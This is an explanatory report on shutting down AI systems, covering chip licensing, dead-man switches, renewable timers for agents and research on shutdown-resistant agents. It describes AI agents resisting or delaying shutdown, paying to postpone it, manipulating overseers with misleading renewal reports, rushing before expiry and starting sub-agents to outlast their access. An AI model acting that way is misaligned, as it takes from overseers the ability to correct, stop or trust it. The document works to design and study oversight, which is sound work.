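Credentials work only where services check them, but a chip could stop an agent without any service's help. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an *operating licence* for the chips that data centres use for AI. Each chip would contain a security module that checks for an up-to-date licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and the module would block the chip if it had no valid key.

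CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls. If smugglers diverted a shipment of chips, the issuer could stop renewing the chips' licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the chips have to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Petrie's design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. It produces a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then deducts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Because the allowance counts operations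 rather than time, a busy chip needs renewal sooner than an idle one. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading AI chip.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting a chip down completely would disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes slowing it gradually instead. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. An hour's computing would take about four days, which would cripple a large training run but might let staff save their work.

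### How far the hardware has come

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that hardware off-switches and remote disabling still needed research and development, although cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the mechanisms secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread. Even if the firms had started when CNAS published its estimate, widespread use would have come between mid-2029 and early 2032. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in data centres would meanwhile stay outside any such system.

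Governments have made more progress on locating AI chips than on shutting them down. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's demands "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the bill cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

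The act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Foster originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that he will propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests requiring new chips to prove their location to work.

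### Who could hold the power to renew

Whoever renews the licences could shut down much of a country's computing by doing nothing. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would not accept another state having that leverage. A manufacturer would hold the same power, and its government might force the company to use it.

Several governments could share the power instead. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a scenario in which they agree on rules, including one that would require a valid licence for certain large computations. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue licences, mainly so that a thief who obtained one party's key could not use it alone.

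The number of approvals needed to renew a licence also determines how many refusals can stop the chips. Suppose five governments share the power to renew it, and each accidentally fails to answer one request in 100, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed to renew | Chance that a renewal fails by accident | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4.9% | One |
| Any three | About 0.001% | Three |
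| Any one | One in 10 billion | Five |

Requiring all five governments to agree would let any one of them shut the chips down alone, and it would cause frequent false stops. Requiring only one approval would prevent this, but one government could then keep the chips running against the wishes of the other four. Three out of five is a reasonable compromise. A war or a network failure could silence several governments at once, so the risk of an accidental failure would be higher than in the table. Ansari notes that nobody has yet settled what should happen when a party does not respond.

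To guard against accidents, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences to the data centre on a storage device. Petrie also recommends keeping backup copies of the signing keys in several places, since losing all of them would disable every chip for good.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development around the world on demand. Governments would have to decide to use that switch, whereas licences of this kind would expire unless governments kept renewing them.

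### Dead-man switches on computing clusters

Forum writers have proposed simpler hardware that a data centre could install on its own. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, which suggested the mechanical timer on a cluster's power supply, also describes a switch for a model in training. If nobody resets the switch within a week, it shuts down all processing and memory except the minimum needed to protect the model from permanent damage. If an AI system seized control of the cluster and locked the staff out, nobody would reset the switch and the takeover would end within the week.

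The plan's advantage is that nobody has to detect the takeover. But a week is a long time to leave the system running afterwards. The plan also assumes that the staff would stop resetting the switch, which they would have no reason to do if the system concealed what it was doing. The author replies that systems can't yet hide all their deception, but accepts that the switch would not contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

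One commenter objected that the switch works only on hardware that has one. People would also have to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere or persuading anyone to copy it, and the commenter thought that anyone who could guarantee this would probably no longer need the switch. The author replied that losing 60 per cent of a service's processors would immediately make its model less capable. This seems doubtful, because a large service runs many copies of a model side by side, so losing processors would mostly reduce the number of users it could serve. Losing them also wouldn't stop a copy in another data centre.

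But the commenter's conclusion goes too far, because many failures involve no escape. A switch on the cluster would stop an agent that is stuck in a loop there, or one still running there because its owner has forgotten it. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* acknowledges that such a switch could give people a false sense of security, and recommends working on the system's goals as well. The switch is worth having as long as nobody uses it as a reason to drop the measures that keep models from leaving the cluster.

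Another commenter worried that a person who controls the switch might coerce an AI system by threatening to shut it down, if the system had some drive to preserve itself. The commenter thought this unlikely, because the blackmailer's colleagues could report it, but the author accepted that blackmail was worth considering at some point. The same person could also threaten the people who depend on the system, and that threat works even if the system has no such drive. A hospital that schedules its operations with an AI agent has a lot to lose if the only administrator who can renew the agent's authority refuses.

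Whether sharing access reduces this leverage depends on what the access allows. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes giving developers, company leaders, board members and politicians remote access to kill switches, to spread bargaining power among them. If each of them could stop the system alone, this would also increase the number of people who could threaten to do so. With a renewable timer, a second person who can renew independently is enough to defeat a threat to withhold renewal. But the system then needs to deceive or win over only one of two people to keep running.

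## Removing an agent's reasons to influence its renewal

Unlike a ventilator, an AI agent may be able to influence whether someone renews its timer. It often writes the report read by the person deciding whether to renew it. It may also learn from its instructions or files that its access ends at six o'clock unless a manager extends it. If more time would help with its task, it has a reason to seek the extension, even without feelings or a fear of death. In research on this problem, saying that an agent *prefers* one outcome to another usually means only that it reliably chooses the first.

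AI agents have usually complied with orders to shut down, but they have sometimes kept working or put off stopping. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of the seven models they tested complied in every scenario.

### A model of influence

Suppose an agent orders flour for a chain of bakeries and stops unless a manager renews its access. Let V be how much continuing would add to the agent's goal, with stopping counted as zero. The manager renews with probability p if the agent doesn't try to influence the decision, and with probability q if it does. The attempt sets the agent's goal back by c, for example by taking time from its task. The agent can expect pV without the attempt and qV − c with it, so trying to influence the decision serves its goal better when (q − p)V is greater than c.

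If continuing is worth V = 100 to the agent, its chance of renewal is p = 0.6 without influence and q = 0.9 with it, and exerting influence lowers its payoff by c = 10, then the agent can expect 60 without influence and 80 with it. With the other values unchanged, it would do better not to exert influence if c were above 30, q were below 0.7, or V were below about 33.

V can be much larger than the value of one term, because each renewal makes later ones possible. If a term is worth 10 to the agent, and it expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal every time after this one, V is 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which totals 100. If a fixed end date allows only three more terms, V falls to 27.1. Influencing the renewal then gains the agent about 8, which no longer makes up for the 10 it loses by doing so. Adding a fixed limit to a renewable timer therefore weakens the agent's motive to influence each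 renewal, and also stops a process that people have forgotten.

The model treats honest and dishonest influence alike. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. Suppose the flour agent can raise its chance of renewal to 0.9 either by finding better prices, which subtracts 15 from its payoff, or by writing a misleading report, which subtracts 10. The report has the higher expected value for the agent, at 80 against 75.

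Suppose the manager now checks the report against the suppliers' invoices and refuses renewal after finding a false claim. If these checks catch more than about 6 per cent of misleading reports, the agent does better by finding lower prices than by misleading the manager. If they catch more than about 22 per cent, a misleading report is worse for the agent than no influence at all. The checks can work without catching every misleading report, as long as honest work remains a good way to earn renewal.

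The same problem can arise even if the agent calculates nothing. If a company tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the ones that managers renew most often, it will tend to end up with versions that are good at getting renewed. Managers may have renewed some of them because of their reports rather than their work.

### What the agent can still gain under each design

| Design | What an agent that prefers to continue could gain from | What reduces the gain |
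|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | Hiding signs of trouble, or keeping the order from arriving | Monitoring outside the agent; a timer as a backup |
| Renewable timer | Pleasing or misleading the renewer | Independent evidence; a limit on the number of renewals |
| Fixed timer | Rushing before the end, or arranging for work to continue after it | Spending limits; fresh approval for any successor |
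| Dead-man switch | Keeping the operator at the controls, or imitating the sign of presence | A sign that only the operator can produce |
| Watchdog timer | Resetting the timer whatever the state of its work | A second timer that the agent can't reset |

A renewable timer has one clear advantage over a stop on command. An agent that blocks all messages from its manager also blocks its own renewal. But because the agent needs a new approval each term, it has a regular reason to influence the person who approves.

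A fixed timer removes that reason, because nobody can renew it and q is no higher than p, but other reasons remain. If the flour agent's access ends for good at noon on Friday, it might order three months' supply on Friday morning without comparing prices. Biyani and colleagues report similar haste in a model that was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget. It wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

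The agent might also arrange for its work to outlast it, by scheduling orders for the following week, starting a sub-agent with its own credentials, or leaving a note that urges the staff to set up a replacement. The same inequality applies, where V is the value of the work continuing after Friday, p is the chance that it continues without the arrangement, and q is the chance that it continues with it. A designer who sets a fixed timer therefore has to decide what may continue after the timer expires.

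The agent's reason to influence the manager doesn't depend on whether someone acts to shut it down. Under the Israeli plan, letting a ventilator's timer run out was supposed to differ from disconnecting it because the doctor took no action, but the flour agent loses its access either way. It expects the same loss from a 40 per cent chance that the manager will press a stop button as from a 40 per cent chance that the manager will fail to renew, so it has the same reason to spend 10 on reducing the chance to 10 per cent. Telling the agent that nobody will switch it off doesn't weaken that reason.

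A timer may even remove a restraint on the agent. An agent trained to obey orders to stop receives no such order while its timer runs down, and it can ask for another week without breaking a rule.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that this is hard. They also apply to a timer if "nobody renews" replaces "somebody presses the button".

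In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. He assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Interference carries no penalty, which corresponds to c = 0 in the model of influence, so any positive V is enough for the agent to interfere.

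The second theorem suggests that V will seldom be exactly zero. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. This gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to a short life with three. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to prolong or shorten its life.

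This result requires *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

Thornley's third theorem concerns patient agents, which sometimes accept less now in order to get more later. Thornley proves that even a minimally patient agent will in some cases give up part of its goal early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and that a more patient agent will give up more. This is awkward for designers because most useful work requires patience. If the flour agent will spend a morning comparing suppliers to save money next month, it may also spend a morning preparing a persuasive request for renewal.

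One possible response is to limit the agent's goal to the current term. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the usual worry by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Dalrymple replied in a 2022 forum post titled *You Can Still Fetch the Coffee Today If You're Dead Tomorrow*, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) cites. An agent that valued only what it achieved before six o'clock today could be patient all day and still gain nothing from an extension. But it would have no reason to leave the flour orders in good condition for tomorrow, and it might rush as six o'clock approached. Developers would also have to make sure that training had given it such a limited goal.

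### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. He calls one possible course of an agent's life, up to its shutdown, a *trajectory*, and suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The flour agent would prefer a one-day life in which it saves £500 to one in which it saves £400, and likewise for two-day lives. But it would have no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life, however much it saved in either.

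People sometimes have preferences a little like this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, and still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. But that person would prefer the mint to pistachio if it were improved enough, whereas Thornley's agent would not prefer a longer life to a shorter one however much the longer life were improved.

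An agent that lacks a preference, in Thornley's sense, chooses at random, which raises the worry that it would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent will never be certain how long it has left. It may stop early or late whether or not it resists, and its choice affects only the probabilities. The agent therefore compares resisting with not resisting separately for each length of time it might run.

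Thornley works through an example in which an agent makes paperclips:

| Option | If it stops early | If it stops late | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip but makes it much more likely to run for longer. An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late. He calls this *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. Similarly, someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe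 the ice cream seller to bias the spin.

In the model of influence, a neutral agent ignores the gain of (q − p)V and counts only the cost. It wouldn't spend 10 to raise its chance of renewal from 0.6 to 0.9. It would still look for better flour prices, because lower prices are better however long it runs. Developers wouldn't have to teach it to distinguish satisfying a manager from manipulating one. Thornley considers this a major advantage over training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown.

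Neutrality does less to prevent influence that takes no extra effort. Thornley's proof that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting uses some resources, and this assumption fails if a flattering report takes no more effort than a plain one. Neutrality also permits influence that helps with the task itself. In a discussion below the forum post *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers accepts that the proposal alone gives no guarantee about sub-agents. A neutral agent would start them if they helped enough at every possible length of its run, even if they went on working after it stopped. The researcher adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't use resources to keep its sub-agents secret, so people could probably notice them and intervene.

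Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. People may want an agent to run longer if it can collect far more by doing so, but in a simple test a neutral agent chooses the longer run only half the time. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful because they act as if they were certain they can't affect when they will stop, so they still plan for the time they may have.

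A renewable timer would reduce the harm from this weakness, since the manager decides how long the agent runs. But a neutral agent may not remind the manager that its renewal is due if doing so takes any effort. The timer has to send the reminder, or false stops will become more common.

### What training has achieved

In 2025, Thornley and colleagues reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that they had trained simple agents to be both neutral and useful in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Those agents stored what they learned in a table. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks instead, and tested their agents on grids the agents had never seen. The agent collected coins before a time limit and could postpone its shutdown by stepping on a particular square, so it could in effect renew its own timer.

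During training, the agent went through the same grid 32 times. The more often it had already chosen a particular length, the less it earned for coins collected at that length. Since it couldn't remember its earlier attempts, its best strategy was to choose between the lengths at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available.

On new grids, these agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even choice, while agents trained in the ordinary way scored zero. The neutral agents were also 11 to 18 per cent better at collecting the coins available in the time they chose. But this measure excludes coins that an agent missed by stopping early, which is the loss that worries Thorstad.

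*Towards shutdownable agents* describes a later experiment with two small language models. Each model could accept a penalty to postpone shutdown. This raised its expected score, even though the penalty lowered its score for a run of any given length.

| Model | Average probability of paying to postpone shutdown | Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 62% | 59% |
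| Qwen3-8B, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 23% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of problem, but it was still far from complete. An agent that faced the new kind of problem once every working day and chose at Qwen's new rate would give something up to postpone its shutdown at least once in about five weeks out of six. If it always took its most likely option, it would hardly ever do so.

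When the trained Qwen model lost nothing by postponing shutdown, it was close to indifferent about whether to do so. This fits the theory and confirms that a designer can't rely on neutrality to stop an agent from influencing its shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so. The Llama model learned a cruder rule and avoided postponing shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length.

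An earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues more closely resembles renewal by a manager. They gave a smaller Llama model the option of influencing a human overseer in order to run longer. The model chose this option 91 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 47 per cent of the time after training for neutrality. These were short written choices, and Cullen and colleagues leave tests with more complex agents to future work. A company could use such training as one of several protections, but these results don't yet justify letting an agent write its own case for renewal.

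### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot aims to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a planned action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 40 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 12 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action is good or bad, they will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 24 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the person in control.

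This depends on the person's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. In this example, the robot does better by acting at once if the person decides wrongly more than a third of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people may correctly judge that they should shut a system down and still not do it, because they want to keep its benefits.

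A renewable timer suits such a robot if the manager thinks about each renewal. The robot would want the manager to have accurate information, since a mistaken renewal would defeat the robot's goal. If the manager renews out of habit, the robot learns nothing from the renewal about what the manager wants.

Thorstad uses a related argument against Thornley's first theorem. An order to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about human preferences should take this into account. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, unless one also assumes that they badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them.

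The end of a term is weaker evidence than an order that the manager wants the agent to stop, because it may only mean that the manager is ill. Suppose there is a good reason to stop the flour agent in one term out of 1,000, and the manager always declines to renew it then, but also forgets to renew it in one out of every 1,000 other terms. When a term ends without a renewal, there is only about a 50 per cent chance that the manager meant it to. An agent that wanted to do what the manager wanted could reasonably suspect a mistake and look for a way to continue.

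The manager can remove this doubt by recording a refusal instead of letting the time run out. The agent should stop either way, but with a recorded refusal, the agent and any colleague it asks for more time can see that the stop was intended.

### Giving the agent shutdown as a goal

Conitzer considers making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI would normally be unable to shut itself down, so it would do the useful work instead. If it became capable enough to be dangerous, it would use its new abilities to switch itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

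The idea has precedents. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed, for an idealised learning agent, that merely shifting the scale of its rewards could turn it from self-preserving to suicidal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to train this goal with rewards, and that it would avoid some dangerous side effects of other goals and provide tripwires for dangerous abilities.

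Conitzer's design puts the AI inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as the designers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability gives the AI a quick way through it. For example, if the designers fear that the AI will gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear it will manipulate people, they can set puzzles about human thinking that are easier than manipulating a person.

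He then raises many objections to his own idea:

- The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.
- It might delay while it changed the world to make its shutdown more certain, or waste its time looking for a way out.
- Training might give it a different goal from the intended one.
- People might respond to a shutdown by restarting the AI behind a stronger inner barrier, which would defeat the purpose.
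- People might come to depend on an AI that couldn't shut itself down for years, and then one day could.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the valve would prevent dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. Any set of abilities that makes a system dangerous must be more than enough to get through the inner barrier. Before developers build a dangerous system, they must test one that can get through the barrier. That system must immediately press the button. The developers must then stop building more powerful systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. He reports no experiments, so the idea has less evidence behind it than training for neutrality.

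For an agent like this, V is negative. If V is −100 and the manager renews with probability 0.6, the agent expects −60. If it gives up 10 to lower the chance of renewal to 0.3, it expects −40. A renewable timer would therefore give the agent a reason to do bad work, or even cause harm, so that the manager would refuse to renew it. Nate Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent that wanted to be shut down might manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

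Conitzer suggests a variant in which people promise to shut the AI down if it does its job reasonably well. A manager could do this with a timer, renewing the flour agent only while it had orders to complete. The agent could then stop by finishing its orders. But it would also have a reason to make unfinished orders look finished, so the manager would still need the suppliers' records. A fixed timer would remove the agent's reasons both to work and to deceive, because it would stop on the same date whatever it did.

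The timer does help with dependence. If the agent stops for a day every month, the bakeries will find out whether they can still order flour without it.

### Who should renew, and on what evidence

The renewer should be someone who answers for the results and loses little if the agent stops. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's output faces the temptation Conitzer describes. Requiring a second person's approval means the agent has to influence both people, but it also raises the risk of a false stop. The agent shouldn't be able to choose who decides, or try another renewer after a refusal. It also shouldn't be able to contact the renewer privately about the decision, because a false claim is more likely to be caught when other people can read it.

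The evidence should come from records that the agent can't write or edit. For the flour agent, these include the suppliers' invoices, the bakeries' delivery notes and complaints from staff. The agent's own report can help the manager decide where to look, but the manager should check a random sample of its claims. In the earlier example, catching a small share of false reports was enough to make honest work the better option for the agent. The manager should also ask whether the task still needs doing, since an agent can do a task well after people have stopped needing it.

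Companies should also avoid rewarding an agent in training for getting renewed. Such rewards would teach it to value renewal and to use whatever methods had led people to renew it.

An agent should have no control over:

- the clock, the length of its term and the limit on the number of renewals
- the credentials that expire and the services that check them
- the reminder, the renewer's answer and the record of both
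- the approval of any copy, sub-agent or scheduled job that would outlast it
- money or permissions that it could use up in a rush before the end

The designer can also lower V by making the task less dependent on one agent. If the flour agent's unfinished orders pass automatically to a person or to another agent with its own approval, the flour agent's shutdown barely disrupts the task. An agent that cares about getting flour to the bakeries then has less reason to keep itself running.

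An agent that stops promptly when its time runs out may still have influenced its earlier renewals. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that its definition of not resisting shutdown allows this, because an agent can improperly influence the decision and still satisfy the definition by shutting down later. It describes a stricter standard by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, *shutdown instructability*, which rules out such influence.

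A company can estimate how much an agent influences its own renewal by randomly splitting renewal decisions into two groups. In one group the managers see only the independent records, and in the other they also see the agent's report. If they renew 60 per cent of the time in the first group and 90 per cent in the second, the report's estimated effect is 30 percentage points, which is q − p in the model. The company should then investigate a sample of the renewals in the second group. If the reports were accurate and added something the records lacked, the company can improve the records. If the reports were misleading, it should stop using them in renewal decisions.

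## Deciding what is owed, and who answers, when an AI system is left to expire

A patient may die if a ventilator's timer runs out by mistake. When this happens with an AI agent, the harm usually falls on the people who relied on it. Some philosophers also ask whether ending an AI system could wrong the system itself.

### Building an end into an artificial mind

In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) considers a future AI system that matters morally as much as a person does. The system wouldn't age, and with electricity, repairs and software updates it could run indefinitely. Gibson argues that cutting off its power would be like letting a person starve, because what a mind is made of makes no moral difference. Unlike the duty to support a person, which ends when that person dies, the duty to support this system might never end.

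Designers might therefore write an instruction into the system's code that shuts it down irreversibly on a certain date or after a certain number of operations. With this fixed timer, they would get the system's benefits without having to pay for it indefinitely.

The designers might defend themselves with the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described. Suppose parents choose to implant an embryo that will be deaf instead of one that will hear. As long as the deaf child's life is worth living, the child can't say the choice was harmful, because the other choice would have produced a different child. Altering the genes of a single embryo to make it deaf would be different, since that child would have existed either way. The designers could say they likewise chose a mortal system over an immortal one, so the mortal system has no complaint.

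Gibson replies that adding a shutdown date is more like altering one embryo. Designers could change the colour of a system's display without creating a different system, and he thinks the same is probably true of adding a shutdown date. But he admits that so large a change might produce a different system. The designers would then have to choose which to create, and he suggests the principle, from debates about embryos, that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life.

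Gibson's reply is convincing for timers like those on today's agents. An expiry date on an agent's credentials does not change the model behind it, so the same system would exist without the date. The designers would have a stronger defence if they had trained the model differently to prepare it for an end.

Gibson compares building an end into an AI system to altering an embryo so that the person lives for 40 years instead of 80. He considers the AI case worse, because the person would have died anyway, whereas the system had no limit until the designers gave it one. This reason is doubtful, since a limit of 10,000 years and a limit of one week both make an endless life finite, but the week is obviously worse. The harm seems to depend on how much worthwhile existence the system loses.

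An end might also be good for the system. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl thought people with unlimited time could put everything off, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought they would get bored. Gibson answers that designers needn't build a system that procrastinates or gets bored. If the system came to find its existence unbearable, it could ask someone to stop it, which would suit it better than a date chosen before it existed.

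The best argument for a built-in end is safety. If a system seized power, its expiry date might end its rule, as death ends a dictator's. But Gibson points out that the system might delete the date, copy itself or build a successor without one, and that the date would also end a system that did only good. He concludes that prudence favours a built-in end but doesn't justify the harm, because the strongest reasons for it concern people's interests, not the system's.

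This conclusion may be too strict, since people accept some restrictions on the innocent to protect others. For example, health authorities can quarantine a traveller who may turn out not to be infected. But they can release the traveller when the danger has passed, so the comparison supports a power to pause a system better than it supports a built-in, irreversible shutdown.

### A limit set in advance and a limit added later

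Suppose a company builds a system with human-like moral status and announces beforehand that it will run for five years, which is all the company can afford. Another company builds a similar system without a limit and decides two years later that it will run for three more. Both systems run for five years, but the second company takes away time that its system would otherwise have had. The first company takes nothing away if it would never have built its system without the limit, just as a neighbour who lends a pump for one day takes nothing away when the day ends.

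The first system therefore has a weaker complaint about the limit, but it may still have a claim to continue. If a couple had a child only because they planned to stop feeding it after five years, the child would still need food as much as any other when the time came, and the plan would not excuse the parents. Similarly, if somebody could keep the first system running at a reasonable cost, an announcement made five years earlier doesn't settle whether it should stop.

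A fixed timer is a poor choice for such a system because the designers must set its lifespan when they know least about it. A renewable timer at least lets somebody examine the system before it stops, but that person shouldn't be the one who pays for its electricity. Gibson warns that companies might sell mortal systems more cheaply than immortal ones, which would make a mind's lifespan depend on the buyer's budget.

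### Why stopping an AI system need not resemble death

Gibson's designers make the shutdown irreversible on purpose, but most AI systems can be restarted. A language model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, and a company can store these in a file after it stops running the model. An agent also has a *state*, which includes its instructions, notes and a record of what it has done. If somebody saves both, the agent can later resume its work on another computer.

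In Gibson's view, a system that moves to new hardware remains the same individual if its code stays intact. A system restored from a complete copy should then also be the same individual after a gap, and stopping it would be more like anaesthetising a patient than killing one. But a doctor who could wake the patient and never did would take as much of the patient's life as a killer would. A saved copy allows a mistaken shutdown to be corrected only if someone is willing to restart the system.

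In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model it retires and store a report with the weights. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

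Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Storing a model takes far fewer resources than running it for the public. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

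That hope has no date attached, and the promise to keep the weights could end if the company closes. Weights alone also wouldn't let a customer's agent resume its old work, because without its saved state the agent would have the same abilities but no record of the task.

### Whether present systems have moral status

A developer owes these things to the systems themselves only if the systems have *moral status*, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Gibson assumes that a future system has moral status but doesn't claim that present ones do. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

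Those who think an AI system might be conscious can point out that scientists haven't agreed on what produces consciousness, so running on chips doesn't rule it out. Sceptics can reply that language models learn from human writing, and would write about fearing being shut down whether or not they felt anything. For the same reason, a retirement interview is weak evidence of how a model fares, though it may still record a request that the company could easily grant.

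Suleyman has also called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argues that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. A model that learned to value its own survival would have more reason to influence its renewal. But a company can store a model's weights without training the model to care about them.

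A designer can choose a stopped state without settling this dispute. Saving an agent's weights and state lets operators reverse a false stop or investigate a deliberate one, and it avoids an irreversible loss if the agent turns out to matter morally. But the saved state may contain private data, a thief might copy the weights, and restarting an agent that misbehaved may bring back the fault.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

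Duties to the people an AI system affects are far less speculative. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a system that is causing harm. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure fixed in advance, and left out 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

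In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops, and companies, public authorities, courts and infrastructure providers accounted for the rest. Perez didn't count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. When a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

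Somebody could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 cases but didn't. A stop by default could help most in these cases, because it doesn't require anyone to act. In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means to carry it out. Perez judged that 506 of these cases lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system, while 126 lacked the technology. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

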